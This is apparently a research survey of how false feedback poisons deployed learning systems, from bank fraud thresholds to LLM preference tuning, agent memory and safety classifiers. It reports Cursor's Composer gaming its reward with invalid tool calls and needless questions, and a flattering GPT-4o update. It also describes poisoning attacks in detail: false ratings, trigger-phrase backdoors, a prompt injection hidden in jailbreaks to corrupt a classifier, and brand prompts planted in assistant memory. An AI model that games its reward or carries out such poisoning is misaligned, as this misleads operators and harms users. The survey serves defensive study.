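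The method also assumes that the kinds of unfamiliar case don't change and that the reviewers are always right. The margin covers bad luck in sampling but not false labels. If a reviewer wrongly marks an unfamiliar case as familiar, the estimate loses that case, or five cases' worth of evidence if it came from the random check. The loss is greater when checks are rarer. If a bank samples one in 10,000 of its lowest-scoring payments, one false "not fraud" verdict hides the evidence for 10,000 frauds. An attacker can't choose which payments the bank samples, so exploiting this weakness probably requires influence over the reviewers.

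*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method to update the scoring model as well as the threshold. It also assumes expert labels and leaves noisy feedback to future work. In tests where the data stayed the same, updating the scoring model let the system handle many more familiar cases alone while keeping the error rate below 5%. When the kind of unfamiliar case suddenly changed, the updated system at first let more of them through than a system that had adapted only its threshold, because its scoring model had specialised in the old kind. A better scoring model can reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold can't do, but retraining the model on recent cases can make it worse at others.

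### How ratings change a language model's weights

A language model gives each possible response to a prompt some probability, and preference tuning adjusts the weights to shift these probabilities. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability in a frozen copy made before the update. The quantity

r(x, y) = log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

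measures how far the update has moved a response. It starts at zero, becomes positive if the response becomes more likely and negative if it becomes less likely.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs in which someone preferred response y₊ to response y₋. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single ratings, where f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Training tries to make the following quantities as small as possible, in the form given by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*:

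DPO: −E[ log σ( β( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ) ) ]

KTO: E[ 1 − σ( fβ( r(x, y) − z(x) ) ) ]

E is the average over the training records. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the result responds to changes in r. In KTO, z(x) measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the frozen copy on that prompt. DPO widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, while KTO raises responses people liked and lowers those they disliked, relative to the model's general movement.

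For example, with β = 0.1 and one DPO pair, both values of r start at zero, so the sigmoid term is σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in r rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626. Widening the difference further keeps reducing the loss, but each equal increase reduces it by less than the one before.

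Because both objectives average over records, each record pushes the weights a little and the pushes add up. If 30 users like a certain kind of answer and 30 dislike it, their pushes largely cancel, but if nobody rates it down, all the pushes go the same way. Neither formula has a term for who sent the rating or whether the response was true, so 30 coordinated accounts have the same effect as 30 sincere users. An attacker may only need to outnumber the users who rate answers to the same kind of prompt, and for an obscure topic there may be very few. Hillel and colleagues found that false feedback changed a model's behaviour under both objectives.

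Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fit KTO directly, but DPO needs pairs, and users rarely see two answers side by side. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs from ordinary conversations. A language model classified user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and gave feedback, such as a request for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. When a user gives such feedback, a model uses it to rewrite its earlier answer, and the rewrite and the original form a DPO pair.

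The team also tested the method on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed to the faulty step without supplying the answer. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The method can turn a complaint into a correction, but the model writes that correction and may get the user's meaning wrong. A false complaint can also lead the model to replace a good answer with a worse one. The team discards rewrites that a separate model scores below the original, and reports that filtering for quality is essential with data this noisy.

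### Cursor's two loops

Cursor's Tab model shows each edit it predicts as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

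0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when it estimates a lower chance. The actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

The arithmetic is the same as for the bank's threshold and has the same weakness. One false acceptance cancels the penalty for three rejections, so if 5% of the suggestions in a category receive false acceptances, the model gains by showing suggestions that honest users accept only 21.1% of the time.

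The team could have used a threshold instead. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a small separate model to score the situation from 11 features and showed no suggestion when the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the Tab model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions. It trains the model with policy gradient, a method that makes actions that earned high rewards more likely and those that earned low rewards less likely. The method works properly only on actions that the current version took, so the company must release each new version to users before collecting data for the next step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

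Cursor reported that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which means the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. The gain came from removing unwanted suggestions, which helps programmers who find them distracting but doesn't show that the model became better at predicting edits.

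Composer also gets its rewards from users' responses, and part of the reward depends on the model's edits. Jackson and colleagues describe this signal as noisy even when it comes from the current version, so each update needs a large batch of interactions. The cycle of about five hours keeps most of the data current. Older data would also increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The comparison tests showed small gains in persistent edits and satisfaction, and a 10.3% drop in response time.

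Composer exploited its reward by making invalid tool calls and asking needless clarifying questions, neither of which was penalized. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. The second was harder to fix because clarifying questions are sometimes appropriate. Without a change to the reward, the model would have edited less and less.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming a reward is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they need. Their examples support this only in part. Users who received a question instead of an edit may have been annoyed, but the reward didn't reflect that, and the team found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited. The argument also depends on users wanting good code, which is not true of someone who sends false signals.

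Cursor also plans to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work. This could improve the model for each group, but each group has fewer users, so each user would supply a larger share of the signals.

### Changing what the system remembers

Some systems can learn from a signal without training. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) studies a detector that looks for defects in photographs of manufactured parts. The detector stores numerical descriptions of small patches from normal parts, and flags a new part if the description of any of its patches is too far from the stored ones. When it flags a normal part and an inspector marks the part "normal", the system adds the descriptions of that part's patches to the store, and the change takes effect at once.

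The team started with ten photographs of good parts in each of 15 categories. Corrections significantly improved detection in 12 categories and harmed none. In the median category, they closed 66% of the gap to a detector built from the full training set. The team simulated the inspector's verdicts from the known answers, so every verdict was correct.

Nearly all of the gain came from feedback on false alarms. The system can also respond to a missed defect by removing the stored patches that resemble it, but this had almost no effect. The updates therefore led the system to accept more parts but hardly ever to reject more, much like adjusting a threshold using only dismissed alerts.

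A false "normal" verdict could do considerable damage because each photograph yields 784 patches, while the smallest store built from a full training set held only 470. Abbas and colleagues recommend a filter that admits only patches sufficiently different from those already stored, because redundant patches can disturb decisions that were already correct. This filter would do little to protect against a defective part marked as normal, since the patches that show the defect are likely to be the most unusual.

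Language-model agents can store written rules instead. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job* with 97 simulated banking tasks. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model, searches about 700 policy documents and changes records in a database. The task succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. The memory began empty, and each agent attempted every task four times. After each conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote a short rule for what to do in a given situation. It could retrieve the rule in later conversations, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

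The team compared two levels of feedback. The first was a verdict, which showed only whether the agent had succeeded. After a failure, the agent could record what to avoid but could not claim to know the right action. The second was a correction, which came after a failed attempt and gave the verified sequence of actions. The control agent searched the same documents but remembered nothing between attempts.

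| Agent and feedback | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

Corrections helped Mistral Large solve more new tasks than verdicts did. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 with verdicts. But after solving a task, the agent solved it again on the next attempt more often with verdicts (88% of the time) than with corrections (65%). One plausible explanation is that with verdicts alone, the agent could retain only solutions it had found itself, which may be easier to repeat.

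The rules one model wrote also helped another. Mistral Large reached 28.9% when given the rules Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% with Mistral's rules. But within a single model's run, rules from earlier tasks gave no clear advantage on the first attempt at a new task. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to handle a recurring situation, but not that it becomes better at banking in general.

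Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory product they tested, and they ran each condition only once. The feedback contained no errors, unlike feedback in a real deployment. Their safeguards prevent some mistakes. For example, the agent cannot save rules until the conversation has ended and the verdict has arrived. But the agent has instructions never to contradict or weaken a rule labelled as verified. If a false correction produced such a rule, later experience could not easily overturn it, and every agent that shared the memory could retrieve it.

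### Speed, reach and reversal

| Route | Speed | Reach | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | After each reviewed alert | Cases that score between the old and new thresholds | Restore one number |
| Weights | About two hours for Tab and five for Composer, often months elsewhere | Potentially any output, including responses to prompts that nobody rated | Reload an earlier version |
| Memory | At once, or after each conversation | Cases similar enough to use the stored entry, in every system that shares the store | Delete the entry and anything derived from it |

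A threshold change is the easiest to undo, but undoing it doesn't recover the verdicts analysts would have given on payments that raised no alert while it was in effect.

Reloading old weights removes the effects of false signals, but also everything useful the model has learned since those weights were saved. OpenAI could withdraw the whole GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but an operator who wants to remove only the false ratings generally has to retrain the model without them. The longer the false signals go unnoticed, the more good updates the operator loses or has to repeat.

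Stored entries are easier to find and delete individually, as long as they remain separate. In the memory that Tablan and colleagues used, automatic processes merge similar entries and derive new rules from groups of related ones, so a false rule can survive in another form after someone deletes the original. The parts detector discards patches at random when its store is full, so deleting the patches from a false verdict doesn't bring back the good ones they displaced unless the operator kept a copy.

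One override can also take all three routes. A bank might use a dismissed alert to raise its alert threshold, add the alert to its next training set and store it as an example of a harmless payment. If the dismissal turns out to be wrong, the bank has to undo its effect in all three places.

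## Who can send false signals, and what they have achieved

The damage from a false signal depends on who sends it. A customer who lies about one payment sends one false signal, which the bank may doubt. A bribed analyst can dismiss any alert in the queue, and the system treats each dismissal as an expert's judgement. An operator has to work out who could send false signals and how much each of them controls.

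### Five kinds of sender

A sender may control the input (such as a payment or a prompt), the verdict on it, and the number and timing of the signals.

| Sender | Input | Verdict | Volume and timing | Possible aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single user | Own payments, prompts or messages | Own ratings and edits | From a few signals to several hundred, at any time | Plant a false claim; get a fraud accepted |
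| Many coordinated accounts | The same, on every account | The same, on every account | Thousands, in a burst or over weeks | Get spam delivered; bury a competitor |
| Insider or bribed reviewer | Usually none, unless an accomplice supplies cases | Decisions on other people's cases | As many as the caseload allows; can wait for one particular case | Protect accomplices; earn a bribe |
| Compromised partner | Records in bulk | Labels in bulk, and perhaps the logs | As much as the partner normally sends | Anything the intruder wants, from sabotage to a backdoor |
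| Automated agent | Whatever its instructions lead it to submit | Ratings, likes and accepted suggestions | Large and continuous | Its owner's aims, or those of someone whose text it reads |

People with different kinds of access can work together. A bribed analyst can close fraud alerts but, working alone, has to wait for suitable ones. A fraud ring can't close alerts, but it can make payments that trigger them. Together they can produce as many false overrides as the analyst's caseload allows. The records would pass most checks, because the analyst is entitled to decide these cases and signs in with a genuine card.

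A partner is another organisation that supplies data, such as a payment processor that reports chargebacks or a contractor that labels examples. Zhang and colleagues list several ways to poison a live system, including manipulating the feedback interface, tampering with telemetry (the usage measurements a deployed system sends back) and controlling the channel that delivers model updates. An intruder at a partner can add false verdicts and can also falsify the data used to check verdicts. For example, if a bank uses chargebacks to check its analysts' decisions, someone who falsifies the chargebacks can make a false override look correct.

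An automated agent may send false signals even if its owner is honest. *The Like Trap* (2026) tested AI agents that browsed a simulated feed and liked posts, in a system that recommends by similarity. The attack introduced poisoned posts in five stages, and the later stages reached the agents mainly after many rounds of use. With most models, the agents liked the poisoned posts more often than the clean ones. An operator who looked only for fake accounts would miss this attack, because the attacker controlled what the agents read and the agents themselves liked the posts.

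Fast feedback also helps attackers. If a model changes every few hours, as Cursor's models do, an attacker can send a batch of false signals, see how the next version behaves and adjust the next batch. Operators sometimes give up useful corrections to avoid giving attackers feedback. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), an early account of email filtering at Google, explains that sorting spam folders by score could encourage users to find and report wrongly filtered messages. But spammers regularly test whether their own messages arrive, and a sorted folder would show them how close they were to succeeding.

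### Attempts against deployed systems

Gmail offers the clearest first-hand evidence that attackers send false feedback in quantity. Taylor and colleagues report that clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" helped to set a reputation score for each source of mail, such as a domain or network address. Gmail immediately labelled messages from sources with very low reputations as spam, so spammers had good reason to want "Not Spam" clicks. To produce them, they had thousands of accounts created by automated programs. They got other people to solve the puzzles meant to prevent this, either for pay or without knowing what the puzzles were for.

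Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein's account establishes that the threat is real, but he doesn't disclose whether any of the attempts succeeded.

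Gmail's honest users could do little to outvote the attackers. Taylor and colleagues note that many people hardly ever open their spam folder. Those who do will report a wrongly filtered message, but they have no reason to confirm that the rest is spam, so almost no one contradicts a false "not spam" report.

Attackers also use feedback against other people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to drag down the CNN app's rating in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. Other attackers boosted legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get its innocent owner punished. The person who appears to benefit from false signals may therefore have had nothing to do with them.

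Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the best-known case of users corrupting an AI system, but its relevance to feedback is less clear. The company released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, wrote that a group of users had made a coordinated attack on a vulnerability the company had overlooked, but he didn't say what it was. Users could get Tay to repeat their sentences, so at least some of the offensive messages required no learning.

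More recently, companies have tried to influence what AI assistants remember. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft researchers examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to make assistants remember a brand as a trusted source or recommend it first. The companies had hidden these prompts behind buttons for summarising a page. The effect varied between assistants and over time. These were legitimate businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, so an operator can't assume that only criminals will try to steer a system.

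None of these cases is a confirmed attack through the feedback buttons of a current language model, and Hillel and colleagues, who studied that kind of attack, don't cite one. A company might not notice such an attack and would have reasons not to publicise it, so the lack of a published case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The evidence so far on whether such an attack could work comes from experiments.

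### An attack that uses only prompts and ratings

Hillel and colleagues gave their attacker only the access an ordinary user has. The attacker can write any prompt and rate any answer, but the model always writes the answers. This is harder than adding false records to a training set, because a thumbs-up can only reinforce something the model has already produced. For example, a model that has no information about an animal called a "wag" would not normally describe one.

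The attacker therefore needs prompts that lead the model to give the false answer about half the time. If the false answer never appeared, the attacker would have nothing to approve. Approving it would change little if it appeared every time, because the model would already give it nearly all the probability on that prompt. The attacker approves the false answers and disapproves the correct ones. The attack succeeds if the trained model also gives the false answer to an ordinary question without the attacker's wording.

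The team checked separately whether models would produce the false answers. GPT-5 did so in 43% of attempts, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%, and Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, in 68%. For the training experiments, the team built datasets that simulated an attacker's sessions. The main results come from Zephyr-7B, and the team checked them on Qwen. A standard training set had 2,000 records: 200 (10%) from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

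| False content and training method | Model chose it over the correct option | Model produced it in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, KTO | 51–65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect at this scale |
| False financial news, KTO | 80.7%, up from 34% | No lasting effect at this scale |
| Insecure code, KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, DPO | 11% | 5% |

For the invented animal, the lower figure comes from prompts that contained only the two possible answers, and the higher one from prompts that also included the question the attacker wanted to affect. Each test question had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the model stopped reliably rejecting the false claim, but not that it came to prefer it. The 65% and 80.7% results are better evidence of a preference.

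The attack also worked when false records were much rarer. With 100 false records about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback, most of which concerns other subjects, does little to counteract the false records.

The model's general abilities hardly changed. In the invented-animal experiment, the poisoned model's score stayed at around 60% on a shortened version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many school and university subjects. The test has no questions about wags, so it wouldn't show whether the model would describe them as real. An operator who checked only such scores would have released the poisoned model.

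The results are much weaker when users ask an open-ended question without offering two answers, as they normally do with a chatbot. The model then went back to its original behaviour on both the animal and the financial news, with training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 records, even when the attacker supplied 40% of them. In a preliminary test with 10,000 records, half of them false, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers, and no single user could plausibly supply half of a large service's feedback.

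The attacker's lack of control over the training examples seems to limit the attack. When the team inserted false question-and-answer records directly, with the same size and poisoning rate, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. Preference tuning can evidently teach a false fact, but a preference the model learns from the attacker's contrived prompts often doesn't affect its answers to ordinary ones. The two kinds of test are also not fully comparable, because for the open-ended tests the team used smaller training steps and three passes through the data instead of one, since the model might otherwise have collapsed.

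Code was the exception. The attacker wanted the model to write code that switches off a check protecting a connection from interception, and 60% of the poisoned model's open-ended solutions did so. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, operators should worry more about false ratings that reinforce an existing fault, such as writing insecure code, than about those that promote false facts, such as invented animals.

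The results under DPO are weaker still. The 11% reported is far below the 51% under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. They don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but even an increase of 11 points would be about a quarter of the smallest KTO effect. The experiment shows that DPO doesn't entirely remove the vulnerability, but it gives little support to the claim that the two methods are equally exposed.

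Other attacks on DPO have had mixed results. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the training pairs favoured responses hostile to AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to prefer those responses in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to their answers to new prompts, possibly because DPO can widen the gap between two responses by making the rejected one less likely, without making the preferred one likely enough to appear. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reached a success rate of about 80% on one task by poisoning 8% of the data for a small model that handles images and text. The effect was strong after two passes through the data and hadn't faded by the fifth. Both attacks put poisoned preference pairs in the training data, which requires more control than a rating button gives.

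Hillel and colleagues showed that an unprivileged user can shift a small model's choices, and sometimes the code it writes. They assumed that the operator trains on every rating the attacker sends, and they acknowledge that commercial services may have safeguards they couldn't test. It remains uncertain whether such a user could change a large commercial model's answers to other users.

### When a safety classifier learns from caught attacks

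Some systems learn mainly from their own misses. Many developers use a separate classifier to block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to do something its developer has forbidden, but new jailbreaks keep getting past it. Under a method called Rapid Response, the operator collects jailbreaks that got through, has another language model write variants of each, and retrains the classifier on the variants. The classifier can then learn to recognise a new kind of attack from a few examples. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the method in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, a set of protections for its more capable models.

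Anyone can contribute to this training data by sending a jailbreak that works. Huang and colleagues studied an attacker who can do this but cannot control the harmless examples or the labels. The jailbreak also contains a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants. The jailbreak still works when the operator checks it, so it enters the pipeline as a genuine example. The injection then makes that model write harmless requests that the attacker chose, and the pipeline labels them unsafe because it treats everything derived from a jailbreak as unsafe. After retraining, the classifier blocks similar requests from honest users.

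Few submissions were enough to poison the training set. It had 6,000 records, half of them harmless conversations and half variants of 900 original jailbreaks. Each original produced about 3.3 variants on average, so the 60 records needed for a poisoning rate of 1% came from 18 originals. These figures are upper limits, because the injection didn't always work. Huang and colleagues warn that one crafted input could expand into hundreds of training examples, but their own experiments produced only three or four per original. The change in content mattered more than the number of variants, because the step that generated them turned a harmful prompt into a harmless one while keeping the "unsafe" label.

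Researchers retrained LlamaGuard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and measured how many harmless requests it blocked. Some attacks targeted questions written in a particular format, including JSON, HTML and YAML, which programs use for structured text. Others targeted questions on a single subject. These measurements are for a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Targeted format | Harmless requests blocked | Targeted subject | Harmless requests blocked |
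|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 100% | Professional law | 98% |
| JSON | 100% | Econometrics | 96% |
| HTML | 100% | International law | 75% |
| YAML | 100% | Machine learning | 73% |
| Plain text | 90.5% | High school biology | 47% |

Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of these requests. The format attacks worked nearly as well on questions the attacker hadn't used, which suggests that the classifier had learned to recognise the format itself. The damage was often narrow. When the attacker targeted one subject, the classifier blocked an average of 4.7% of requests on other subjects, although the attack on econometrics also affected related fields. The attack on multiple-choice questions did wider damage, causing the classifier to block about 22% of plain-text questions.

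An attacker could also target a company. In one test, the classifier blocked 98% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned Claude, a competing assistant. When the team tried to create the same association without a prompt injection, the block rate reached only 6% to 9.5%, so the attack depends heavily on taking over the model that writes the variants.

Making a classifier block harmless requests may also help real attacks get through, because operators can't keep a classifier that stops too many honest users and might raise its decision threshold. Huang and colleagues also found that poisoning the same pipeline could make the classifier miss harmful requests.

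The team tested two defences. In the first, a language model inspected each incoming jailbreak for signs of an injection. On average, it missed 10.3% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The miss rate was higher for some versions of the attack, reaching 24.1% for one that targeted programming tasks. At 10.3%, about two of the 18 poisoned originals would get through. The test measured only detection, not how much harm those two would do after retraining.

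Removing only the injection from a prompt worked badly. In 35% of the correctly detected cases, the cleaning left nothing of the prompt, and in 56% it left traces of the injection's structure. An operator using such a detector would probably do better to discard suspect examples, though this would also lose some genuine new attacks.

The second defence replaced the model that writes the variants with Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. When the team repeated the attack on professional law, the share of harmless law questions that the classifier blocked fell from 98% to 0%. This test covered only one target and one form of the attack. Huang and colleagues caution that their injections were fixed and written by hand, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting them to the defence. They cite other research in which adaptive attacks defeated SecAlign and several detectors,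 and they regard their own attack as a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

The experiments used public models and a reconstruction of the pipeline, so they don't show that Anthropic's own classifiers are vulnerable to the same degree. Huang and colleagues' case against the design is still strong, because the method's usefulness depends on a few new examples changing the classifier quickly, and an attacker can exploit that. They informed the developers they thought might be affected before publishing.

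### Whether the count or the share of false signals matters

For a long time, researchers described the strength of a poisoning attack by its share of the training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter unusable and emphasised that their attacker needed access to only 1% of the training messages. Studies of preference data mostly did the same. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning the human preferences that train its reward model. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) also attacked preference data, and according to Hillel and colleagues, its attacker controlled both the prompts and the responses. If an attack's strength depends on its share of the data, large services are fairly safe, because 1% of a million ratings is 10,000 and few attackers can send that many unnoticed.

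In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the same number of poisoned documents could compromise small and large language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

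Their fine-tuning tests are closer to the updates in a feedback loop. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples in which the model complied whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 records to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

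These results don't transfer directly to user ratings, because the attacker in the experiments wrote complete training examples, including the answers. Souly and colleagues suggest an attacker might do this by infiltrating the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but note that researchers know less about how feasible that is. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, so an attacker might have to keep sending false signals to a feedback loop that runs continuously, or send them shortly before an important release.

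The most important difference is the attacker's trigger phrase, which clean training data almost never contains. Adding more clean records doesn't help because they don't show the model what to do when the phrase appears. Similarly, ordinary feedback rarely mentions the events in the false financial headlines that Hillel and colleagues planted.

Honest signals can dilute an attack when they concern the same cases, so an attacker who targets a narrow topic can dominate it with a tiny share of all signals. Suppose a chatbot receives a million ratings a month, of which 40 concern a small airline's refund policy. An attacker who sends 60 false ratings about that policy supplies only 0.006% of all ratings, but 60% of those about the policy. The same 60 ratings would have almost no effect if the attacker wanted to make the chatbot ruder in every conversation, because a large share of the other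 million ratings would counteract them.

The share also matters whenever a system averages its signals or uses only some of them. The bank's threshold rule from the earlier example depends on the share of false overrides, so the same four a day would matter less among 1,000 alerts than among 100. Similarly, if an operator receives a million ratings but trains on a random 10,000 of them, an attacker who needs 100 false records in the training set has to send about 10,000. If the operator trained on all the ratings, the attacker would need to send only 100.

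The 1% in *Rapid Poison* was 60 records in a set of 6,000, and the study's results don't establish whether 60 would still be enough among 600,000. To estimate its exposure, an operator needs to know both how many false records an attacker could get into one update and how many honest records in that update concern the same cases. Overall feedback volume is the easiest figure to obtain, but it gives neither count and can make a system look safer than it is.

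## Screening signals before they are used

An operator can reduce the number of false records in an update by checking signals before training on them. Some checks take far more computation than others. Looking up an account's age takes one database query, while measuring how a single record affects a model means training the model again. It makes sense to run the lighter checks first, so that fewer signals need the heavier ones.

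### The sender

The sender's authority is the easiest to check because it follows from a rule. If customers may confirm only payments on their own accounts, the bank can refuse every other confirmation without estimating anything. The other sender checks can only raise suspicion. An account opened yesterday is more likely to belong to an attacker than one with five years of ordinary purchases, and few people rate 400 answers in an hour. Zhang and colleagues propose recording the sender's authority, submission rate and an anomaly score with every feedback event. They also suggest looking for bursts and for feedback at fixed intervals, since both usually come from scripts.

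However, attackers can buy old accounts with good reputations. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) simulated an attack on a model that uses Twitter posts to predict which software flaws attackers will exploit. Their simulated attacker posted from accounts with established follower counts, and they note that such accounts can be bought on black markets or taken from hacked users. A hacked account's age and history are those of its real owner.

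Coordinated accounts are harder to disguise, because they have to act on the same cases to have much effect. Suppose a travel assistant can recommend 10,000 hotels, and two accounts each rate 20 of them. If they chose at random, they would share 0.04 hotels on average. Two accounts that share 15 are probably working together, even if they use different devices and networks. Honest users overlap more than random choice would predict, because popular hotels attract more ratings, so the operator should measure their normal overlap before setting a limit. A shared device or network address is weaker evidence. All the nurses on a ward may use one computer, and a rule that treated them as a single attacker would discard the whole ward's feedback.

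Sender checks would miss a bribed analyst or an AI agent that liked poisoned posts, since both use genuine accounts.

### The batch

False signals that look normal one at a time can still add up to an unusual total for one topic, product or group of users. Suppose a bank's analysts review 5,000 alerts a week and override 20% of them. Furniture shops account for 200 of the alerts, so about 40 overrides a week would be normal there, and chance typically moves that count by about six. If accomplices add 20 false overrides, the increase is more than three times the usual variation for furniture shops. The same 20 would not stand out in the bank's overall total, which typically varies by about 28 from week to week.

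Monitoring many small groups produces false alarms. A bank that monitors 1,000 groups and sets the alarm at three times the usual variation should expect one or two a week. Legitimate changes will also trigger the alarm. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of the infection alert rose sharply when universal masking ended, and a batch check would have flagged the rise even though it had nothing to do with an attack. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine a group's data before training on it, but does not by itself justify discarding the data.

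Zhang and colleagues list other patterns to look for, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region, or one customer's key supplying 90% of the failures reported for a tool. They also recommend comparing the events that users' software sent with those the analytics system received, since a mismatch may mean that someone altered the record in transit. Another check they propose is whether answers with lower safety scores receive higher ratings. Sincere users could produce that pattern too, as they may have done with the flattering GPT-4o update, but the operator would want to know about it either way. These proposals come from a position paper, so their error rates still need to be measured in each system.

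All batch checks need a baseline, and an attacker who moves slowly can shift it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector they attacked uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic. The detector treats variation along those patterns as normal and flags the rest. An attacker who controls one hub can add junk traffic that makes one route vary more, until the detector treats large swings on that route as normal. A flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline can then pass along the route without raising an alarm.

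On clean data, the detector missed 4% of these floods. After one week of junk traffic that added an average of 10% to the volume on the affected links, it missed 24%. Spreading the attack over time worked better for the attacker. Raising the volume by only 5% a week for three weeks gave a flood a 50% chance of passing undetected. Using more patterns did not help the detector. Rubinstein and colleagues planned to try robust versions of PCA, and later developed a defence for this detector in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009).

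The same thing can happen to an alarm on overrides. Suppose the bank compares the override share for furniture shops with the previous week's and sets the alarm at a jump of five percentage points. An attacker who adds two points a week never triggers it, and after ten weeks the share has gone from 20% to 40%. If the bank compares each week with a fixed reference month instead, the alarm goes off in the third week. But legitimate changes also add up over time, so the bank has to update the reference periodically, preferably with cases that independent reviewers have checked. If the bank's threshold adjusts itself, the bank should also track the threshold, because the overall override share would look normal.

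Suciu and colleagues describe another defence that uses time, called micromodels. The operator divides the training data into periods and trains a separate model on each, and the models vote on whether each record is safe. A short attack can corrupt only a few of the models. The method depends on accurate timestamps, and a slow attack that reached most of the periods would corrupt most of the models.

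### The record

An independent reviewer can catch a false verdict directly, especially if the reviewer decides without seeing the first one, but a team may not have time to review every signal. Wu and colleagues give a rate of 300 alerts a day for a ten-person team, which would need 333 days to review 100,000 signals. Reviewers can instead check a random sample, plus the signals that failed a quicker test. Later outcomes such as chargebacks can also expose false verdicts without a reviewer, but they can arrive weeks after the signal. An operator who updates a model every few hours would have to hold back many signals while waiting for them.

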